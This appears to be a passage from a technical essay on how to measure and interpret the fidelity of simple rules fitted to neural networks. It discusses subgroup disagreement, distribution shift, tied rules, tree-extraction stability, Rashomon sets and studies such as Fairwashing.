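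This matters when networks trained in the same way learn different things. Suppose the bank's network rejects every applicant of a certain type, who make up 6.25% of applications, but only one of the five retrained networks learned to reject them. The pooled outputs reject these applicants only about a fifth of the time, so omitting this exception from a rule adds just 1.25 percentage points to its measured disagreement. The best-fitting rule would omit the exception, and its score would include only about 1.25 of the 6.25 points of disagreement that the omission adds for the network in use.

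Cross-fitting therefore describes the kind of network the training method tends to produce. A bank that retrains its network every month may want this, since a description of this month's network could soon be out of date. But a rejected applicant or a regulator asking about a decision needs a description of the network that made it. Outsiders usually couldn't use cross-fitting, because it requires the training data and the means to retrain the network several times.

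### One average over many kinds of input

Fresh inputs from the right source avoid these problems, but the score is still an average over that source. If the inputs fall into separate groups A₁, A₂ and so on, then

overall disagreement = Σ (share of inputs in Aₖ) × (disagreement within Aₖ).

A rule can disagree with a network about most of a small group without much effect on the overall disagreement rate. If the two disagree on 4% of applicants and 5% of applicants are self-employed, they could disagree on 80% of the self-employed applicants and on no one else.

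In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) measured this effect for local surrogates, which describe a model only near one chosen input. Burger trained a network to separate two classes of points in a plane and chose 50 points where the network was almost undecided. Burger then drew 3,000 random points around each one to fit a simple surrogate, and 4,500 more from the same distribution to test it. The table shows the average squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities.

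| Distance from the chosen point | Share of test points | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.054 |

The surrogate is least faithful close to the point it is meant to explain. The typical difference there is about 0.33 in probability (the square root of 0.109), against 0.23 overall. In Burger's comparison with a constant prediction, the surrogate's squared difference was on average 74% lower than the constant's over the whole neighbourhood, but only 26% lower close to the chosen point.

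The overall figure is a correct estimate for the whole neighbourhood, and cross-validation on points from the same distribution would give nearly the same one. Burger argues that the distributions used for fitting and evaluation are separate choices. Fitting may need many widely spread points, but the evaluation should use the inputs that the explanation is about. For a rule describing a whole network, this means reporting disagreement separately for any group that matters to the reader. Each group needs enough queries of its own, since 1,000 random applications would include only about 50 from a group that makes up 5% of applicants.

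### Inputs from elsewhere

When a rule is used on inputs from a new source, its old score can still give an upper limit on its disagreement with the network. If no kind of input is more than three times as common in the new source as in the old one, disagreement is at most three times as high. A rule with 4% disagreement on the old source would then have at most 12% on the new one. But if the new source contains inputs that the old one never produced, the old score sets no limit on disagreement for those inputs.

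Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested such inputs in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of correctly nested brackets. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the models had to predict a closing bracket at least ten positions after the opening one. To do this, a model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. It uses an attention mechanism, which compares vectors (lists of numbers) to decide which earlier brackets to use.

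The researchers simplified this mechanism in several ways and compared the simplified models' predictions with the original's. One method keeps only the few directions in which the vectors vary most, calculated from 1,000 training sequences. Another makes the model use only the highest-scoring earlier bracket, instead of combining information from several as it normally would.

| Test sequences | Original model's accuracy | Four directions kept | Only the top-scoring bracket used |
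|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets | Perfect | Nearly 100% agreement | Close agreement |
| New arrangements | Nearly perfect | Clearly lower agreement | Close agreement |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Clearly lower agreement | Lower agreement |

These simplified models aren't readable rules, but the number of directions kept is a choice much like rule length. Someone who chose it by testing agreement on familiar arrangements would have concluded that four were enough. (The familiar test sequences were also shorter than most training sequences. To keep length from explaining the whole difference, the researchers tested short and long new arrangements separately.)

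Relying on a simplified model could lead someone to underestimate or overestimate the original's accuracy. The version with four directions failed on new arrangements that the original handled almost perfectly. The version that used only the top-scoring bracket was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting, although it had passed the test on new arrangements. Agreement on one unfamiliar kind of input therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on another.

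Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified vectors preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lose finer details. The coarse information may be enough on easy, familiar sequences. Calculating the main directions from more varied sequences might reduce the problem. However, they warn that a detail can matter for new inputs but account for little of the variation between vectors. The simplification could then discard it even if the sample included the new inputs.

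Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in somewhat larger models that predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained only on Java, and the simplified versions agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Some of the largest gaps were in repeating a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one part of the attention mechanism reduced agreement on this task to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference, perhaps because human-written code gives other clues about which bracket comes next. All these models were small and trained for the experiments, and the researchers left larger language models to future work.

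Eshbaugh later found a drop in agreement for a much simpler surrogate. Eshbaugh trained a network and its linear surrogate on Californian house prices from the middle 80% of the income range, then tested how well the surrogate fit the network in the highest and lowest tenths. R² was about 0.65 in the middle and in the highest-income tenth, but only 0.289 in the lowest-income tenth. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's behaviour there is highly nonlinear.

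The drop could also have occurred because the network gives more similar predictions for low-income homes. R² compares the surrogate's squared error with the variance of the network's outputs. If the squared error is 0.05 and the variance is 0.14, R² is 0.64. If the error stays the same and the variance is halved, R² falls to 0.29. Low variation can instead inflate a rule's fidelity, because a rule that always answers "no" scores nearly 100% wherever the network almost always answers "no". Scores from different sources are therefore easier to compare when they are reported with the raw error and the score of a constant answer.

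The surrogate predicted the real prices better than the network did in the highest-income tenth, but clearly worse in the middle range. R² between the two models was about the same in both ranges, so it did not reflect this reversal.

### Inputs that never occur

Trepan and the method of Bastani and colleagues both depend on generated inputs as queries. Some generated inputs are impossible, though, such as a loan applicant with two types of employment. If someone sets five yes-or-no employment attributes at random, 27 of the 32 possible combinations are impossible, because each applicant has exactly one type of employment.

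Numerical data have similar problems. Burger generated new records from a census dataset by adding bell-shaped random noise to five numerical columns. About 73% of the generated records were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses, which the dataset defines as zero or more. When both values are zero in the original record, each has a 50% chance of becoming negative, so at least one does 75% of the time. Preserving the correlations between columns did not change this. Drawing from the 150 most similar real records produced no impossible values, but this method can only return records already in the data.

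In another experiment, on six columns of the same dataset, Burger approximated a random forest using this resampling and using LIME, a widely used method that generates inputs around a case and fits a linear model to them. On real records near each case, the average squared difference between surrogate and forest was 0.0172 for surrogates fitted to LIME's generated inputs and 0.0064 for those fitted to resampled records. The two methods differ in several ways, including how far from the case they sample, so unrealistic inputs may not explain the whole gap.

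Realistic inputs also have a drawback, since very few of them may fall in the region of interest. For this reason, *ReasonX* estimates the fidelity of some of its rules by drawing 10,000 points uniformly from the region a rule covers. According to the paper, this estimate can differ from fidelity on the actual data because uniform sampling ignores the relationships between attributes.

Jaakkola and colleagues expect formulas fitted to all input combinations equally to do best on average over all distributions. They don't prove this, but the proof is short. If every distribution is equally likely, each combination has the same average probability. A formula's average disagreement is then the share of combinations on which it is wrong, which is also its disagreement under uniform sampling.

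The claim is correct but is a weak reason to sample uniformly. A bank's network will receive applications from one source or a few similar ones, while the average over all distributions includes many distributions made up mostly of impossible applicants.

The source of the inputs can also change the rule length that cross-validation selects. The toy network reverses the majority of x1, x2 and x3 when x4 to x7 are all true. Suppose no real applicant has all four of those attributes. The nine-symbol majority formula then agrees with the network on every real application, so a longer formula cannot score better in cross-validation, however many queries there are. On uniformly sampled inputs, the majority formula disagrees with the network 6.25% of the time, and with enough queries cross-validation selects the exact formula, which has 36 symbols. If the bank later opens a branch where a quarter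 of applicants have all four attributes, the majority formula will disagree with the network on all of that quarter.

### Limiting the description to a stated range

Someone who fitted the majority formula to real applications could reply that it was never meant to cover others. A loan network's behaviour on impossible applications affects nobody, and including it would make the description longer and less useful. Burger similarly recommends that an evaluation start by specifying the intended inputs. If the purpose is to study hypothetical inputs, the explanation should make that clear.

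This is a good reply when readers can tell whether a case is within the range. "For applicants who don't have all of x4, x5, x6 and x7, the network follows the majority" is completely accurate. The condition, ¬(x4 ∧ x5 ∧ x6 ∧ x7), has eight symbols, so the condition and the rule together have 17, compared with 36 for the exact formula. They are shorter because they don't specify what the network does outside the range.

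But someone who had queried only real applications wouldn't know to write this condition. They could say only where the inputs came from, for example "applications received by our existing branches in 2026". A reader with an application from the new branch would know that the description might not apply to it, but couldn't tell whether it did.

To judge how realistic generated records were, Burger measured each one's distance from its nearest real neighbours and flagged those that were unusually far away. This flagged 35.9% of LIME's generated records and 10.1% of real records held back for comparison. A reader could use the same check to spot a new application that is unlike those used to test the rule. The check can't show whether the network treats that application differently, and it will flag some ordinary applicants.

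The reply is weaker when people want the description to help them anticipate how the network will behave in new situations. Friedman and colleagues give this as a main reason for studying simplified models, since understanding a network should ideally help people foresee its failures on unfamiliar inputs. A rule limited to familiar inputs can't do that. Someone with this aim could leave out a whole branch or year in each round of cross-validation, so that every score comes from a group that wasn't used to fit the rule. They could also query the network on plausible future applications, which need no labels. Both approaches test the rule only on the kinds of change that someone thought to include.

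## Equally faithful rules that say different things

Premise 4 of the argument for transfer is that a rule chosen by cross-validation describes the network rather than the sample. Scores on fresh inputs from the right source can show that a rule's fidelity is genuine. But two rules with the same fidelity can describe the network differently, and the scores then give no basis for choosing between them.

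Suppose every manager at one bank has a company car and nobody else does, so the attributes x1 ("manager") and x8 ("company car") always agree among applicants. The toy network outputs the majority of x1, x2 and x3, reversed when x4 to x7 are all true, and x8 has no effect on it. Two formulas of length 9, one for the majority of x1, x2 and x3 and the other for the majority of x8, x2 and x3, give the same output for every applicant. Their scores are therefore identical in every fold, however many applicants the bank has. If the other attributes are independent and evenly split, both formulas have 93.75% fidelity.

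Changing x8 alone distinguishes the rules. For an applicant with x2 true and x3 false, switching x8 changes the x8 formula's answer but not the network's output. Half of all applicants have different values for x2 and x3, so a test on ten randomly chosen applicants would miss the difference less than once in a thousand tries.

If x1 and x8 differ for 1% of applicants, cross-validation can separate the formulas too, but it needs a large sample to do so reliably. The formulas give different answers for only 0.5% of applicants, so a sample of 100 has a 61% chance of including none of those applicants, while a sample of 1,000 will include about five.

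*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) uses a similar construction to prove that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can still mislead. The black box checks whether one number is at least zero, and the surrogate applies the same check to another number that always equals it.

### Which rules people trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested how such rules affect readers. They used data on about 32,000 defendants to build a black box that predicts whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The black box was a set of readable rules, so they could show it to people and ask whether those people trusted it. It used race and gender, which the law students in the study thought a bail decision should ignore, but not earlier jail terms or missed court dates, which the students considered most relevant.

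The researchers then fitted three surrogates to the black box's outputs, controlling which attributes each could include. Each of 41 students saw either the black box or one surrogate and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
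| Surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The percentages are rough because each row covers only about ten students, but the difference between 10% and 88% is too large to dismiss. Those two surrogates differ in fidelity by less than one percentage point. A surrogate can leave out race and still match the black box because other attributes carry much of the same information. The students reached opposite conclusions even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations.

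### Ties without correlated attributes

Rules can also tie when all the attributes are independent. On uniformly random inputs, the toy network has six best formulas of length 5, apart from different ways of writing them. All six disagree with it on exactly 17.2% of inputs. Two of them are

x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3) and x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3).

The formula on the left implies that a "yes" requires x1, while the one on the right implies that x1 alone is enough. Neither is true of the network. The other four formulas imply the same things about x2 or x3.

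The formulas tie because length 5 is too short to express the majority, so each one gets a different part of it wrong. More queries can't break the ties, but raising the cap to 9 allows the majority formula, which beats all six. A reader who insists on very short rules is therefore more likely to get one of several equally good but incompatible descriptions, and which one depends on the sampled queries.

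### Would another sample give the same tree?

Zhou and colleagues, who fit decision trees to random forests, developed a test for this dependence. At each node of the tree, they generate inputs by adding small random changes to real cases, query the forest, and score every candidate split by its Gini index. The Gini index is the chance that two cases drawn at random from the same group belong to different classes, so a good split lowers it.

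Let Δ be the difference between the best split's score and a rival's after n queries, and let V/n be the estimated variance of that difference. A second sample of the same size has its own random error, so its difference varies around Δ with variance 2V/n. The chance that the rival would win on the second sample is then about

p = Φ(−|Δ| / √(2V/n)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Adding up these chances for all the rivals gives an upper limit on the chance that a second sample would lead to a different split. If the total is above a chosen level α, the method draws more queries. It estimates the sample size it needs as

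n′ = n(z_α / z_p)²,

where z_p and z_α are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the current total and the desired level. With a current total of 25% and α set to 10%, a sample of 1,000 has to grow to about 3,600.

Halving the difference between two splits quadruples the number of queries needed to tell which is better. If the splits are tied, as they are for "manager" and "company car", no number of queries is enough. Zhou and colleagues therefore cap the queries at each node, and the method takes whichever split is ahead when it reaches the cap.

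In a simulation with five attributes, a five-layer tree was fitted to the same forest 100 times at each of three caps, 10,000, 100,000 and one million queries per node. The trees became more alike as the cap rose, and at the highest cap all 100 had the same structure. Their agreement with the forest hardly changed, so measuring held-out fidelity could not have revealed that the trees fitted with smaller samples differed from one another.

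Zhou and colleagues then compared their method, with a cap of 500,000, to one that draws a single set of queries nine times the size of the training data. For each of eight datasets, they used each method to fit 100 six-layer trees to a forest. Two trees count as the same only if every split uses the same attribute and threshold.

| Dataset | Different trees, single set | Copies of the most common tree | Different trees, adaptive queries | Copies of the most common tree |
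|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 1 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 2 | 6 | 69 |
| Car evaluation | 70 | 7 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model | 100 | 1 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Cardiotocography | 100 | 1 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 1 | 26 | 18 |
| White wine | 100 | 1 | 25 | 30 |

The two methods again had similar fidelity. With a single set of queries, fitting the tree twice would almost always give two different descriptions of the same forest.

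Even the adaptive method leaves some variation, because each split has a small chance of changing and a tree can have many splits. A six-layer tree has up to 31. If each has a 95% chance of recurring, the whole tree recurs only about 20% of the time. This helps explain why a third of the nodes in Bastani and colleagues' trees changed between extractions even with 20,000 samples per split.

Lu and Lee (2022), in *Distillation Decision Tree*, note that Zhou and colleagues studied only one splitting score and didn't establish general conditions under which splits stabilize. They prove that, for the usual scores, the chosen split approaches the best one with an error proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of queries. Ten times as many queries therefore bring a threshold about ten times closer to its final position. The proof assumes uniformly drawn inputs and a single best split, and the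 company car example violates the second assumption.

Stable extraction can also hide good alternatives. With a million queries per node, a slightly better split can be chosen every time. The reader then sees the same tree after every extraction and never learns that a tree built on another attribute would have been almost as faithful.

### Stopping before the tree copies accidents

Zhou and colleagues' stopping rule deals with another kind of variation, which comes from the sample of patients used to train the random forest. A different sample would give somewhat different predictions. Statisticians have shown that if each tree is trained on a random subsample, these predictions approximately follow a normal distribution, whose variance can be estimated from the trees already in the forest.

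The rule uses this variance to decide whether to split a node again. It generates ten inputs that reach the node, records the forest's predictions for them, and estimates the variances and covariances of those predictions under changes in the training data. It then uses a chi-squared test to check whether the ten predictions differ by more than this variation would explain. Zhou and colleagues repeat the test on ten sets of inputs and average the p-values. A high average means another split would probably reproduce noise in the forest.

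The rule was tested on 500 simulated datasets in which the outcome depended on whether one attribute was above 0.5, plus random noise, so the correct tree has a single split. At a 5% threshold, the rule allowed this split in all but three datasets and never allowed a second split.

Cross-validation can't provide this protection, because a forest's predictions on new queries reproduce chance patterns in its training data. Of the three sources of chance variation discussed earlier, the split test covers which queries were sampled, and the stopping rule covers which examples happened to be in the training data.

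On real data, the rule rarely took effect. The trees for the depression questionnaire and for a dataset on reoffending reached their maximum depth before the p-values became large. Only one of the 15 splits in the reoffending tree had a p-value above 0.05, at 0.06. With the depression tree, a person answers at most five of the original 88 questions, and the tree agrees with the forest about 90% of the time, so its length was limited by what people could use. The rule also needs a formula for the teacher's variance, and Zhou and colleagues knew of few for models other than random forests. For a neural network, someone could train several networks on different samples and compare their outputs, but this takes much more computation.

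### Listing all the good rules

Instead of making one choice repeatable, researchers can list every rule that is nearly as good as the best. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, for the existence of many models that explain the same data about equally well. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, give each tree the score

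(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of leaves),

where λ is the price of an extra leaf. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose score is at most 1 + ε times the best one.

Their algorithm, TreeFARMS, was the first to list the complete set for sparse decision trees. For each partly built tree, it calculates the lowest score that any completion could reach. If that score is above the limit, it discards the partial tree and all its completions. On the reoffending data, with ε at 15% and λ at 0.005, the set contains about 10¹² trees. On a smaller benchmark, Monk2, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ trees in 46 seconds. The methods that refitted trees to random subsets of the data found about 20,000, so refitting is a poor way to estimate how many good trees exist.

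These counts include many logical duplicates. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) converts the trees in four such sets into a standard logical form and finds that a substantial number have identical decision logic, with the same tests in a different order. The number of distinct forms is therefore a better measure of how much the descriptions differ.

The lists have become much easier to compute. PRAXIS, the method in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026), quickly estimates how good a tree each split could lead to, and drops the split if the estimate is outside the limit. On the Churn dataset, which has 472 yes/no attributes, PRAXIS took 35 seconds. The exact method from *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), which lists trees from best to worst and can stop at any point, took more than 34 hours. Wherever Heile and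 colleagues could compute the exact set, PRAXIS found at least 98% of it on average.

Such a list can show which parts of a description are reliable. Xin and colleagues calculate each attribute's importance in every tree and report the lowest and highest values. In a survey about accepting coupons for bars, two attributes that record how often people go to bars were the most important in all the good trees. In the reoffending data, the number of earlier offences was very important in some good trees. An attribute whose importance varies widely may be replaceable, as "manager" is by "company car".

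The list also includes the best tree for the cases that remain after any k of the n cases are removed, if ε is at least 2k/(n × best score). With a best score of 0.2, an ε of 10% is enough for the removal of any 1% of the cases.

All these trees describe data labels, although the algorithms would also work on a network's outputs. Vidal and Ferry note that equally accurate classifiers of data labels can often disagree about individual cases. High fidelity limits such disagreement between surrogates, because two rules that each match a network on 98% of inputs can give different answers on at most 4%, even if they mention entirely different attributes. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) varies the model being explained, using sets of equally good models to test whether explanations are faithful.

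The closest work on surrogates is *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019), which shows how a company could exploit the choice among surrogates. Its algorithm fits many rule lists to a black box's outputs and ranks them by a weighted sum of disagreement with the black box, length and unfairness, measured as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. For a random forest that predicts income, this difference was 13 percentage points. The algorithm found a rule list with 90.8% fidelity and a difference of 5.8 points. Gender was the second most important attribute in the forest but the least important in the list. The researchers found similar lists for other black boxes, including a neural network. Fidelity fell as they gave fairness more weight, so these lists were slightly less faithful than the best ones, but an outsider shown only the chosen list could not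 make that comparison.

### Matching outputs and matching reasons

A stricter test can require the rule to match more than the outputs. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, studied networks that read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of other rows without further training. For each network, they proposed a simple rule that turns its internal representation of the rows into a prediction. They call such a rule faithful if it meets four conditions:

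- Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's.
- Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the network's.
- Its predicted classes agree with the network's on held-out rows, with a score of at least 0.8 after correcting for chance agreement.
- It still holds when the researchers preserve only the parts of the network that the rule names.

For the network TabPFNv2, the rule is a vote in which each labelled row counts in proportion to the attention it receives at layer 9. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the representations of each class and picks the class with the nearest average. The TabPFNv2 rule met all four conditions on 40 of the 49 datasets, and the TabICLv2 rule did so on 43. A voting rule for a third network, Mitra, had a correlation of 0.89 but failed because it was 4.5 points less accurate than the network.

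The three networks have almost equal accuracy, between 85% and 86%, but their rules aren't interchangeable. The class-average rule gets 52% accuracy on TabPFNv2's representations, and the voting rule gets 47% on TabICLv2. An intervention on TabPFNv2 directly supports the voting rule. When the researchers made layer 9 give every row equal attention, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the same as always guessing the most common class. This shows that the network depends on the attention pattern, but later layers may also contribute.

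Some rules are still almost equally accurate. On TabICLv2's representations, the class-average rule is 85.4% accurate, a nearest-neighbour rule 85.6% and a linear classifier 85.9%. Biloš and colleagues prefer class averages to the linear classifier partly for their simplicity, since they need no fitted parameters.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that agree on outputs also agree on reasons. Their surrogates are other language models, which researchers might study in place of a model whose internals they can't access. The team gave 11 models yes/no questions about short passages and compared how strongly each model favoured one answer. They then removed one sentence at a time and compared how much each removal changed that preference. The table shows the median r² (the share of variation accounted for) between pairs of models.

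| Part removed | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on the effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| One word | 0.719 | 0.168 |

Across all the benchmarks, agreement on predictions was higher than agreement on the effect of removal in 360 of 385 comparisons. Part of this gap arises because both models usually answer correctly. Among questions whose correct answer is "no", the two kinds of agreement were 0.407 and 0.429. Among questions that both models answered correctly, agreement on the effect of removal was over 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for agreement on predictions. A short rule can likewise score well because it and the network are both usually right, though for different reasons.

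The same comparison works for a rule and a network. They can respond differently to a change only if they disagree before or after it. The share of inputs on which they respond differently is therefore at most the disagreement on the original inputs plus the disagreement on the changed ones. For the x8 formula, the disagreement is 6.25% on real applicants but 50% after switching x8, so checking the changed inputs reveals the mistake.

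A rule can have high fidelity even on changed inputs and still miss the effect of an attribute that matters only occasionally. On uniformly random inputs, the majority formula disagrees with the toy network 6.25% of the time, both before and after x4 is switched, which is within the limit. But switching x4 changes the network's output whenever x5, x6 and x7 are all true (12.5% of inputs), and never changes the formula's answer.

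### When any faithful rule will do

Someone who only wants to predict a network's outputs can reasonably ignore most of this. As long as managers and only managers have company cars, the x8 formula predicts the bank's decisions as well as the x1 formula does. Biloš and colleagues similarly say their own rules "are not claims about internal computation". But they value the rules partly for predicting failures. For example, changing the labels of the rows that receive the most attention damages a network that behaves like a weighted vote. Predicting this requires the right rule, because a class-average rule with the same accuracy would predict a different weakness.

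A faithful rule can also be used to audit outcomes if its fidelity is high within each group. A rule's approval rate for a group can differ from the network's by at most the rate at which the two disagree within that group. If fidelity is 99% for both men and women, the difference between their approval rates under the rule is therefore within two percentage points of the difference under the network. High overall fidelity doesn't guarantee high fidelity within each group. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) fitted sparse trees and another kind of readable model to black boxes, and found that fidelity for subgroups differed from the average by up to 13.5 percentage points. An auditor who can query the network on representative applicants can measure approval rates directly from its outputs, without a rule.

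An audit may also have to establish whether the network uses race, or what a rejected applicant could change to get a loan. To answer these questions, the auditor has to change the attribute and query the network again. An auditor who can't do that can at least ask for more than one rule. In a follow-up, Lakkaraju and Bastani let six participants explore different explanations of the same bail model, including ones organised by race and gender, and only one trusted the model. The bank in the company car example could report both formulas and say that it can't tell from its data which of the two attributes the network uses.
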